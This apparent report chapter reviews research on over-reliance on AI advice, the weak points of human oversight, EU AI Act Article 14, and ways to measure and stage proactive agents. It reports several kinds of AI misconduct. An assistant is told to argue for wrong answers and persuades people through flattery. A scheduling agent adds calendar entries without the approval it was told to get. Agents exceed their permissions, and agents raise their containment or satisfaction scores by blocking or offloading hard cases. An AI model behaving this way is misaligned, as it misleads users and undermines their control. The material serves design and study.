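| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so the task was not too hard. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described the research as an alarming sign for cockpit design. But the group with the aid did better overall because the aid was usually right, so removing it would have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

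On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that telling users an agent makes mistakes, as many chatbots do in small print, will not be enough to make them check.

### Following a language model's wrong advice

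A language model can argue for its answer, whereas a warning light can only signal a problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn to discount an assistant that argues for wrong answers. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so that over the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong, or right half the time.

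| How often the assistant persuaded people | Assistant with a record of being right | Assistant with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People soon stopped believing the bad assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback they believed the good assistant no more than the bad one, even though the good one had a perfect record. They mostly trusted an assistant from the beginning and lost that trust only when they saw it fail, rather than starting out wary and gradually coming to trust a good one.

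The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the assistant's arguments against. Real assistants are also right much more often than the bad one, which was always wrong. But such an assistant should be the easiest to detect, and people who got no feedback still didn't detect it.

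Fluent wording seems to be part of the reason. In the same series of experiments, a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer the assistant judged correct. Language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Of the assistants' strategies, flattery was most associated with success. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when people already felt very sure of their own answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People also overestimated the model's accuracy when it gave explanations in its usual style, but less so when its wording reflected its internal confidence.

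Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Overall, the public followed wrong suggestions more often, but there was no significant difference when the AI gave only its reasoning. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Mosier and colleagues found the opposite pattern among pilots. Those with more experience were more likely to miss what the automation had failed to report, and they may have stopped checking after years of flying with reliable equipment.

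### Advice that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments tested advice that people expected. A proactive agent gives advice before the user has thought of a question or an answer. The user may accept the advice more readily because she has no opinion to compare it with, or she may ignore it, as the programmers in Pu and colleagues' study did with about a third of their assistant's contributions.

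Little direct evidence shows which effect is stronger. The closest comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong. In one experiment, participants could ask for the AI's advice, and in the next, the advice appeared automatically.

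| | Said "I don't know" without AI | Said "I don't know" with AI | Answered correctly with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 14% |

Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference to their accuracy. They were slightly less accurate when it appeared automatically, but the two results come from separate experiments with different participants, so the gap may be chance. The comparison was also a weak test, because people who could choose asked for advice on about five of the six questions anyway. Automatic advice beside a question someone is already answering is much less surprising than an agent's message that interrupts other work. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to the AI raised people's average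 confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100, although they became less accurate.

These participants could not look up the answers, so following the advice was not always strictly over-reliance. But they could have said that they didn't know, and they almost never did when an AI was available. Similarly, a user who would have asked her dentist's receptionist about the cancellation policy may not ask if her assistant has already told her what it is.

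### A simulated week with a proactive agent

Oh and colleagues, who found that trust can fall after a single overstep, studied trust in proactive agents more directly. Their 30 participants were 24 students and six professionals, all regular users of language models. They read 14 scenarios, four of them logs of a simulated week, and answered as if they were the user, without using the agent themselves.

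Each log began with an instruction about how much the agent could do on its own. In one, a user taking a language class told it to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposed a 15-minute session and waited for approval. On Day 4, it added a session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The slot was free and the content was right. The agent's work was correct throughout all four logs, so only whether it followed the instruction varied. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7.

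| Agent's behaviour at one rating and the next | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Followed the instruction both times | +0.17 |
| Followed it, then broke it | −1.86 |
| Broke it, then followed it | +1.27 |
| Broke it both times | −0.44 |

In the log where the agent followed the instruction, broke it and then followed it again, trust ended at 3.43, one point below where it started, even though participants rated the last action highly appropriate. One participant wrote that after one wrong action, an agent must "consistently behave well for a long time" to recover trust.

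A simple calculation suggests that this reaction is reasonable, even though the calendar entry was harmless. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that her agent is dependable and breaks an instruction 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is careless and breaks one half the time. After a single breach, the probability that it is dependable falls to 15%. One correct action raises it only to 26%, and it takes six in a row to bring it back above 90%. A breach is strong evidence that the agent is careless, but a correct action is weaker evidence that it is dependable, because a careless agent also behaves well half the time. It would be a mistake, however, for her to trust the agent less to find free slots, which it had done correctly all week.

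Agents can also lose trust by doing too little. In one of the logs, an agent kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead, and trust fell there too. But people minded this less than an agent acting without the approval they had asked to give. In one set of comparisons, participants chose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's instruction about approval and one that followed the instruction but left something out. When the user had asked to approve everything first, 68% chose the agent that followed the instruction. When the user had told the agent to act alone, only 15% did, so the other 85% accepted a needless question to get better work.

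The timing of the agent's work had the largest effect in the study. Participants accepted correct help in 27% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, for example by using up AI time the user needed to finish a job application. They accepted help prepared while the user was away in 98% of cases, even when it contained errors they would have to fix in the morning, and were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes fixing them. A paired comparison in the paper's appendix gives a slightly smaller difference of 68 percentage points.

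That comparison favours waiting, because the immediate help set back the user's own work. In a fairer test, immediate help would take only ten minutes of the user's time and threaten no deadline. Participants still preferred the overnight version in 64% of cases. One participant who wanted immediate help explained that an agent working overnight cannot be corrected if it goes in the wrong direction.

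The study had only 30 participants, most of them students in related fields, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group. Someone checking a short log for a change in behaviour will also notice a breach that a busy user might miss. Some people at Google, where Team Agent was used for months, said that an agent should earn its freedom to act, which fits these results. But it is unknown whether a single breach would damage trust as much over months of real use.

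### Remedies and what they cost

An agent can say when it is unsure. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that the wording matters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. People may also reject correct answers when the agent expresses doubt, so this remedy depends on the agent being well calibrated.

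*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that explanations raised people's trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while links to sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly found that more detailed advice and written explanations changed how often people accepted advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In one version, people accepted 68% of the correct advice and rejected 44% of the wrong advice. In another, they accepted 77% of the correct advice and rejected 35% of the wrong advice.

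An explanation helps if it makes checking an answer easier than trusting it. If an agent schedules a meeting and says "I chose four o'clock because it suits everyone", that sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. If it shows everyone's calendars with the free hour marked, the user can confirm the choice in two seconds. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people think about an answer help them spot false claims, though they take more effort.

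Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with three designs that slow people down, including this one. In a test with 199 people, the three designs reduced over-reliance, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. So this remedy too can replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

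It is useful for a person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, even if they never change their own. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 71% of questions, and those answers will be right 96% of the time. The other 29% need a closer look. If the person sees the AI's answer first and copies it, their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI improves accuracy.

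With a proactive agent, the user can't decide first because she doesn't know there is anything to decide. The agent could present the problem without its solution, for example, by saying "You have two appointments at three on Thursday." She can then work out what she wants before opening the agent's draft reply. This takes her longer, so it makes sense only where a wrong answer would matter.

Feedback had the largest effect in the experiments with language models. When people learned the correct answers, they believed the bad assistant 21% of the time instead of 48%. An agent could give similar feedback by listing its recent suggestions and what happened after each, including the refund request that the shop refused. But for many decisions, people never learn the right answer, or learn it only months later.

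A designer can also let an agent do more as it proves reliable. Kraus (2022), in *User-centred Proactive Dialogue Modelling for Trustworthy Conversational Assistants*, built an assistant that estimated the user's trust during a conversation and adjusted how independently it acted. It did well on trust and usability in tests with simulated users. We still lack evidence that real people's trust becomes more accurate when an agent gains freedom in steps.

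A step-by-step approach also needs more evidence than people tend to expect. If an agent makes no mistakes in 10 actions, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, a user needs 29 correct actions in a row, and for 1% she needs 299. She must check all of them, which leads to approval fatigue. Building up a record this way is therefore practical for small, frequent actions such as accepting meeting invitations, but not for rare ones such as paying a deposit.

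### Does a person in the loop make a system safe?

Companies often answer concerns about an AI system by promising that a person has the final say. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The evidence supports this view. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and the students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

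Adding a second person did not help either. In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some learned that they must verify the aid's instructions, and others also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. None of these measures significantly changed the number of unannounced events that participants missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. With 48 individuals and 48 pairs, the experiment could have failed to detect a small improvement, but it would have detected a measure that reliably prevented these misses.

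A reviewer can even make results worse, as automatic interventions did when they derailed other agents' work in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the same threshold rule means that review helps only if the AI is wrong more than 28 ÷ (28 + 39), or 42%, of the time. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, below that threshold. Similarly, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

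However, one kind of mistake is often worse than the other. If letting through a wrong payment is 20 times as bad as blocking a correct one, the same reviewer is worthwhile whenever the agent is wrong more than 3.5% of the time. This supports human review of a few serious actions but gives little reason to review everything.

Defenders of human oversight reply that these experiments show review done badly, and that people do well when they have enough time, information and authority. Some evidence supports this. Jones and colleagues' participants usually resisted the bad assistant once they had feedback. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's study, people who could correct an assistant as it worked saved some bookings that would have failed if they could only approve its plan. Experienced users of Claude Code have moved from approving each step to interrupting when something goes wrong, which may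 use their attention better.

But Skitka's students had accurate information and full authority, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day. Neither group had a reason to look, because the automation seemed to be working. Time, information and authority are probably necessary for good review, but a reviewer who meets one error in a thousand cases will find it hard to stay alert even with all three.

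### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so an agent that screens job applicants could be covered, while one that moves dentist's appointments normally would not. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

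- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This requirement is stricter than the setup in Skitka's experiment, where pairs shared one screen. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

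None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it, National Law Review reports. The amended text on EUR-Lex sets 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

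The article partly reflects the research, because it calls for effective oversight and treats over-reliance as a known danger. But its remedy is to make people aware of that danger, and teaching Skitka's students about automation bias made no detectable difference to what they missed. Neither article limits how many cases one person may review in an hour. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button, and still send them a case every 20 seconds, unless a regulator decides that "support" includes enough time to read.

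## Testing the design before and after release

A sensible idea can fail in practice, as training against automation bias seems to have done. Designers therefore need measurements to find out which ideas work for deciding when an agent should speak, stop or hand over to a person.

### Counting silences as well as messages

A designer should record every time the agent could have spoken, including the times it stayed silent. A log of sent messages shows needless interruptions, but not when the agent missed a chance to speak or was right to keep quiet. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* proposes that scores for coding agents include deliberate silence.

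Suppose the woman's calendar assistant has 200 chances to speak each day, and she needs help at 10 of them. Its trigger catches 8 of those 10 and fires by mistake at 5% of the other 190. She gets 17 or 18 messages a day and wants 46% of them. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, she would get about 10 messages and want 81% of them.

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | Always silent |
|---|---|---|---|
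| Wanted messages a day | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Unwanted messages a day | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 188.5 | 196.1 | 190 |

In the last row, an assistant that never speaks does better than one that helps her eight times a day. Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to first report how often users need help, and to include false interventions per hour. Over a ten-hour day, the 5% trigger makes about one false intervention an hour and the 1% trigger about one every five hours. If the assistant sends three alerts about the same clash, at most one should count as a success.

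The share of wanted messages also depends on how often the user needs help. A colleague who needs help at only 5 of 200 opportunities would get about 14 messages a day from the 5% trigger and want 29% of them. A trigger that did well in a test on busy managers may therefore annoy people who need help less often.

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 experts judge 8,000 responses by ten language models to simulated events in someone's email, calendar and other apps. The experts accepted silence when it was the right choice. The counts below are out of 800 responses per model and are calculated from the published percentages.

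| Model | Accepted messages and actions | Accepted silences | Silences when help was due | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 401 | 182 | 59 | 583 |
| Grok 4.7 | 500 | 22 | 7 | 522 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 438 | 3 | 0 | 441 |

Grok made the most useful interventions, but Gemini did better overall because it was better at staying silent when it should. Qwen never stayed silent when it should have spoken, but only because it almost never stayed silent. Across the ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. A language model wrote the scenarios, and a single expert judged each response on behalf of an imaginary user, so real users might accept or reject different responses.

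### Why acceptance rates mislead

An accepted offer may have changed nothing, so acceptance rate, which many teams use to judge a proactive agent, can be misleading. Suppose an assistant sends a user 100 meeting reminders. She taps "Thanks" on 90, but would have missed only two of the meetings without a reminder. It also sends her 100 warnings about scheduling clashes. She acts on 40 and would have noticed 10 of those clashes herself, so the warnings solve 30 problems. She accepts the reminders more than twice as often, but the warnings solve 15 times as many problems.

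An agent that learns from acceptance will drift towards the reminders, because it has no data on what would have happened if it had stayed silent. In this problem, called selective feedback, the agent's past behaviour determines which evidence it collects, and that evidence then seems to support the same behaviour.

Rejections are ambiguous too. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out that a user may reject a good proposal because she can't evaluate it. For example, she may refuse a suggestion to rearrange six meetings at once because checking them all would take too long. The paper also shows that the proposals that reveal most about what a user can evaluate may be ones she will probably reject, so an agent that makes only safe offers learns little about her.

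### Withholding some messages at random

A designer can measure the effect of a message by withholding it at random some of the time. Suppose an assistant has 500 warnings about clashes to send across all its users, and the software withholds a random fifth of them. Users resolve 360 of the 400 clashes they are warned about (90%) and 70 of the other 100 (70%). The 70% estimates how often users would resolve clashes without a warning, so the warnings raise the share resolved by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

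Health researchers call a repeated version of this a micro-randomised trial. At each decision point, software chooses at random whether to send a message, and the researchers compare what people do soon afterwards. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial with 287 people who had high blood pressure. Four times a day for up to six months, an app had a 25% chance of sending a message that encouraged either walking or eating less salt, for a total of 187,517 decision points.

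App use rose by 96% in the hour after a dietary message, but people did not report making more low-salt choices over the next day. The walking messages had no clear effect on steps in the next hour (an estimated 1% increase, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 4% rise). A company that measured only app use would have called the messages a success. However, the trial tested immediate effects, and the whole programme improved both activity and salt intake, so the messages may have helped more slowly. The researchers also added the analysis of app use after planning the trial.

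The measured effect of a message also depends on how long people are tracked after it. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, randomised evening messages to 349 users of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. People opened the app within an hour on about 13% of days with a message and 4% of days without one. Over 24 hours, the figures were 35% and 28%. The gap shrank from about 9 points to under 7, so roughly a quarter of the extra visits in the first hour may have been ones people would have made later anyway.

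Designers can also use old logs of random choices to test new rules, if the software recorded the probability of each choice. Suppose it sent messages at lunchtime with a probability of 0.25. To estimate the effect of always sending them, the designer gives each lunchtime message a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4, because it represents four lunchtimes when a message could have been sent. Tang and colleagues explain two limits of this method. It can't evaluate anything the old rule never did, such as sending messages after 10 p.m. And when each message affects how the user responds to the next, the weights multiply. Five lunchtime messages in a row have a combined weight of 4⁵, or 1,024, so a few unusual users can dominate the estimate.

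Withholding help can do harm, so the experiment should exclude urgent warnings, and users should know it is happening. The designer can also limit it to cases near the agent's threshold, where speaking and staying silent have almost the same expected value, so choosing between them at random loses little. To find missed needs, the designer has to run the opposite experiment, in which the agent occasionally speaks when it would have stayed silent. The agent can do this with little disruption by adding a line to the evening digest.

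### Measuring handoffs

Customer service departments often track containment, the share of conversations that the agent finishes without staff. Containment rises when the agent solves more problems, but also when the agent makes it harder to reach a person. In tests by Deng, Li and colleagues, some simulated customers said "never mind" and left, and they would have counted as contained. The damage may appear only later, when customers avoid the chatbot. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

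Satisfaction with the agent is also risky as a single target. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues at the digital bank Nubank note in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) that a company can raise it by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Suppose an agent satisfies 90% of customers with easy problems and 40% of those with hard ones. With 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, it satisfies 80% overall. If it hands all the hard cases to staff, its score rises to 90% even though it has not improved.

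A better measure is whether the right customers reached a person. In a hypothetical example, two agents each handle 1,000 conversations in which 150 customers need a person.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations kept from staff | 900 | 800 |
| Handoffs that customers needed | 60 | 135 |
| Handoffs that they did not need | 40 | 65 |
| Needed handoffs that never came | 90 | 15 |

Agent A has the better containment rate but fails 90 people. In the warranty example, a representative's time costs $6 and a wrong answer costs $40. At those prices, agent A's handoffs and missed cases cost $4,200, compared with $1,800 for agent B.

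The last row is the hardest to measure because those customers' conversations are mixed in with the others the agent kept. Staff can estimate it by reading a random sample. If they read 100 of the 900 conversations agent A kept and find 10 customers who needed a person, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%. They can find more examples by reading conversations in which the customer left after a refusal, but counting these extra conversations would make the estimate too high because they go wrong more often than most.

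The company should also check whether it solved the problem. For a refund, it can look up whether the money arrived. For other cases, CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* recommends asking customers whether their issue was resolved, which is different from asking whether they were satisfied, and counting how many "contained" customers call back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. Either window is too short if the agent promised a refund in five days.

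A repeat-contact rate means little without a comparison group. In the Alibaba experiment described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, customers came back about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats, and people had handled most of those chats. The company randomly assigned 647 workers either to supervise the agent on suitable chats or to handle every chat themselves. The agent had little effect on repeat contacts, but customers' ratings of the suitable chats fell substantially. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would have missed that drop. Ratings are also limited, because customers rated only 17% of the chats.

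### Choosing a confidence limit from test cases

The expected-value rule gives a confidence limit for handoffs, but it assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. A designer can check the limit against test cases with known answers. She sorts the cases by the agent's confidence. For each possible limit, she then calculates coverage, which is the share of cases the agent would keep, and the error rate among those cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 invented cases, using the earlier costs of $8 per handoff, which includes representatives' mistakes, and $40 per wrong answer.

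| Keep cases with confidence of at least | Coverage | Errors among kept cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.0% | $5,120 |
| 90% | 60% | 3.7% | $4,080 |
| 80% | 80% | 6.5% | $3,680 |
| 70% | 90% | 8.6% | $3,880 |
| No limit | 100% | 12.2% | $4,880 |

Each limit is a point on the curve of error rate against coverage. The cheapest limit here is 80%. Lowering it to 70% gives the agent 100 more cases, and it gets 25 of them wrong. Those mistakes cost $1,000, while handing over the same cases costs $800. A manager who asked only for an error rate below 10% might still choose 70%, because the agent does so well on the easy cases that its overall error rate is only 8.6%.

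The curve also shows the effect of a staff shortage. If representatives can take only 10% of cases, the company has to accept an error rate of 8.6%, hire more people or improve the agent. A designer comparing two agents should look at their error rates at the same coverage, because either one can look more accurate by keeping fewer cases. She should choose the limit on one set of cases and check it on another, since the limit that works best on one sample may do so partly by chance. Tang and colleagues recommend the same kind of curve for unprompted messages, where coverage is the share of opportunities at which the agent speaks.

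### Automated judges and simulated users

Staff can read a few hundred transcripts a week, but a large company has millions. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested whether software can judge if an agent escalated a conversation correctly. Under its policy, an agent should connect a customer with a person once the customer has made the same unresolved request three times, in any wording. A message that adds new information does not count as a repetition. The 286 test dialogues included 69 missed escalations and 70 needless ones.

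A language model that reads the policy and the transcript has to compare messages, keep count and apply the rule all at once. SCOPE instead divides the policy into narrow questions for a small model, such as whether a message repeats an earlier request, and combines the answers with ordinary code.

| Small model | Correct verdicts when given the whole policy | Correct verdicts with SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
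| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |

Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two larger models that reasoned at length about the whole policy, scored 89% and 78%. They were also less consistent on a different task, where they changed 37% and 26% of their verdicts at least once in five runs, while two open models running SCOPE's programs changed 5% to 7%. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, the company behind SCOPE. A rival method did slightly better with the two GPT-5.4 models. The policy also depends on counting, which suits code, whereas judging whether a customer sounds frightened is harder to divide into simple questions.

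Even a judge that is right 95% of the time can mislead. Suppose an agent makes the wrong handoff decision in 50 of 1,000 conversations. The judge flags about 48 of them, but also 5% of the other 950, which is another 48. Half of its flags are wrong, and it reports an error rate of 9.5% when the true rate is 5%. If the company knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the total:

(9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 5%

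People have to label a sample of conversations to learn how often an automated judge errs. Gupta and colleagues trust a judge only once its agreement with people passes a set minimum. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a judge each call 90% of handoffs correct at random, they agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44, well below the 0.8 that Gupta and colleagues give as an example of high agreement. Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated and human ratings agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

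Simulated users let a designer test thousands of conversations before putting real people at risk. They are more informative if they can do more than accept or reject a proposal. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated user can also ignore a proposal and look for more information first. For example, if an agent proposes a meeting when the user has seen only the first line of an email, she may open the email before deciding, which suggests the agent spoke too soon.

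Simulations are least reliable for predicting how people will feel about an agent. In tests by Oh and colleagues, language models rated how much a simulated user would trust each agent. Claude Opus 5 scored above 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, although it acted with the level of independence the user wanted only 52% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the rating models seem to have given high scores for good work even when the agent lacked permission to do it.

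Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores in simulated conversations and results with Nubank's customers. They release a new version of the agent to customers only if it matches or beats the current one in offline tests, and then compare the two in a randomised test. In one of five deployments, the share of problems solved without staff dipped because requests to the language model sometimes failed, a fault that a test of the agent's wording would not reveal. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting bad versions but does not reliably predict how much a good one will help.

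### Releasing the agent in stages

The agent can first run silently. It makes every decision and logs what it would have said or done and how confident it was, but sends nothing. The designer then compares the log with what users did. For example, if a user resolved most of her scheduling clashes herself within minutes, warnings about them would have added little. This stage exposes false alarms and attempts to exceed permissions without annoying anyone. But the agent still needs people's consent to read their email, and a silent test can't show how they would react to its messages.

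Next, a small group of users opts in, and the agent starts withholding some of its unprompted messages at random. Volunteers probably like the agent more than other people would. In the Drink Less trial, 40% of users declined to take part. So a good result with volunteers justifies inviting more people, but not switching the agent on for everyone.

The company can then widen what the agent may do, one kind of action at a time. Tang and colleagues distinguish reading, drafting, making reversible changes, writing to other people, and making irreversible commitments. Each needs its own test. Gartner similarly advises companies to start with problems the chatbot reliably solves and to expand only after it has performed well. Even after a successful trial, the agent still needs each user's permission.

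At every stage, the company should decide in advance what would count as failure, because a team that has spent a year on an agent can usually find a reason to excuse poor results. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment with a sales agent, shows how to set such limits. Compared with having no agent, returns could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points and complaints by at most 0.05 per 1,000 visitors, and no unauthorised offers were allowed. The agent stayed within all three limits.

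The whole plausible range of an error rate should fall below the limit, since a small sample can look good by chance. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that a customer support agent made critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.6%, well below the limit of 5%. But 0.7% would still mean 70 critical errors in 10,000 segments, so the right limit depends on what such an error does to the customer. The company then monitored the agent for about five weeks and continued expert review. Average daily satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, though a steady average could hide a few serious mistakes.

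For the assistant and the shop's agent, the limits might look like this:

| Result | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| More than two unwanted messages per user per day | Move everything except urgent news to the digest |
| Any action without permission | Require approval for all actions of that kind until engineers find the cause |
| Random withholding shows no benefit after three months | Stop sending that type of message |
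| More than 5% of sampled conversations needed a person and didn't get one | Hand over more cases of that type |
| Repeat contacts two points above the comparison group | Return those cases to staff |

The company should also decide in advance how often it will check its measures. If a measure has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck in any week, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 weeks. For most measures, the company can reasonably wait for a second bad week before acting. It should act on a single unauthorised action, because one is enough to show that a safeguard failed.

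When the company changes the language model, it should return the agent to the silent stage, since it has to recheck the confidence limits anyway. The designer can do this quickly by running the new model on the decision opportunities in the old log and reading only those where the two models disagree.
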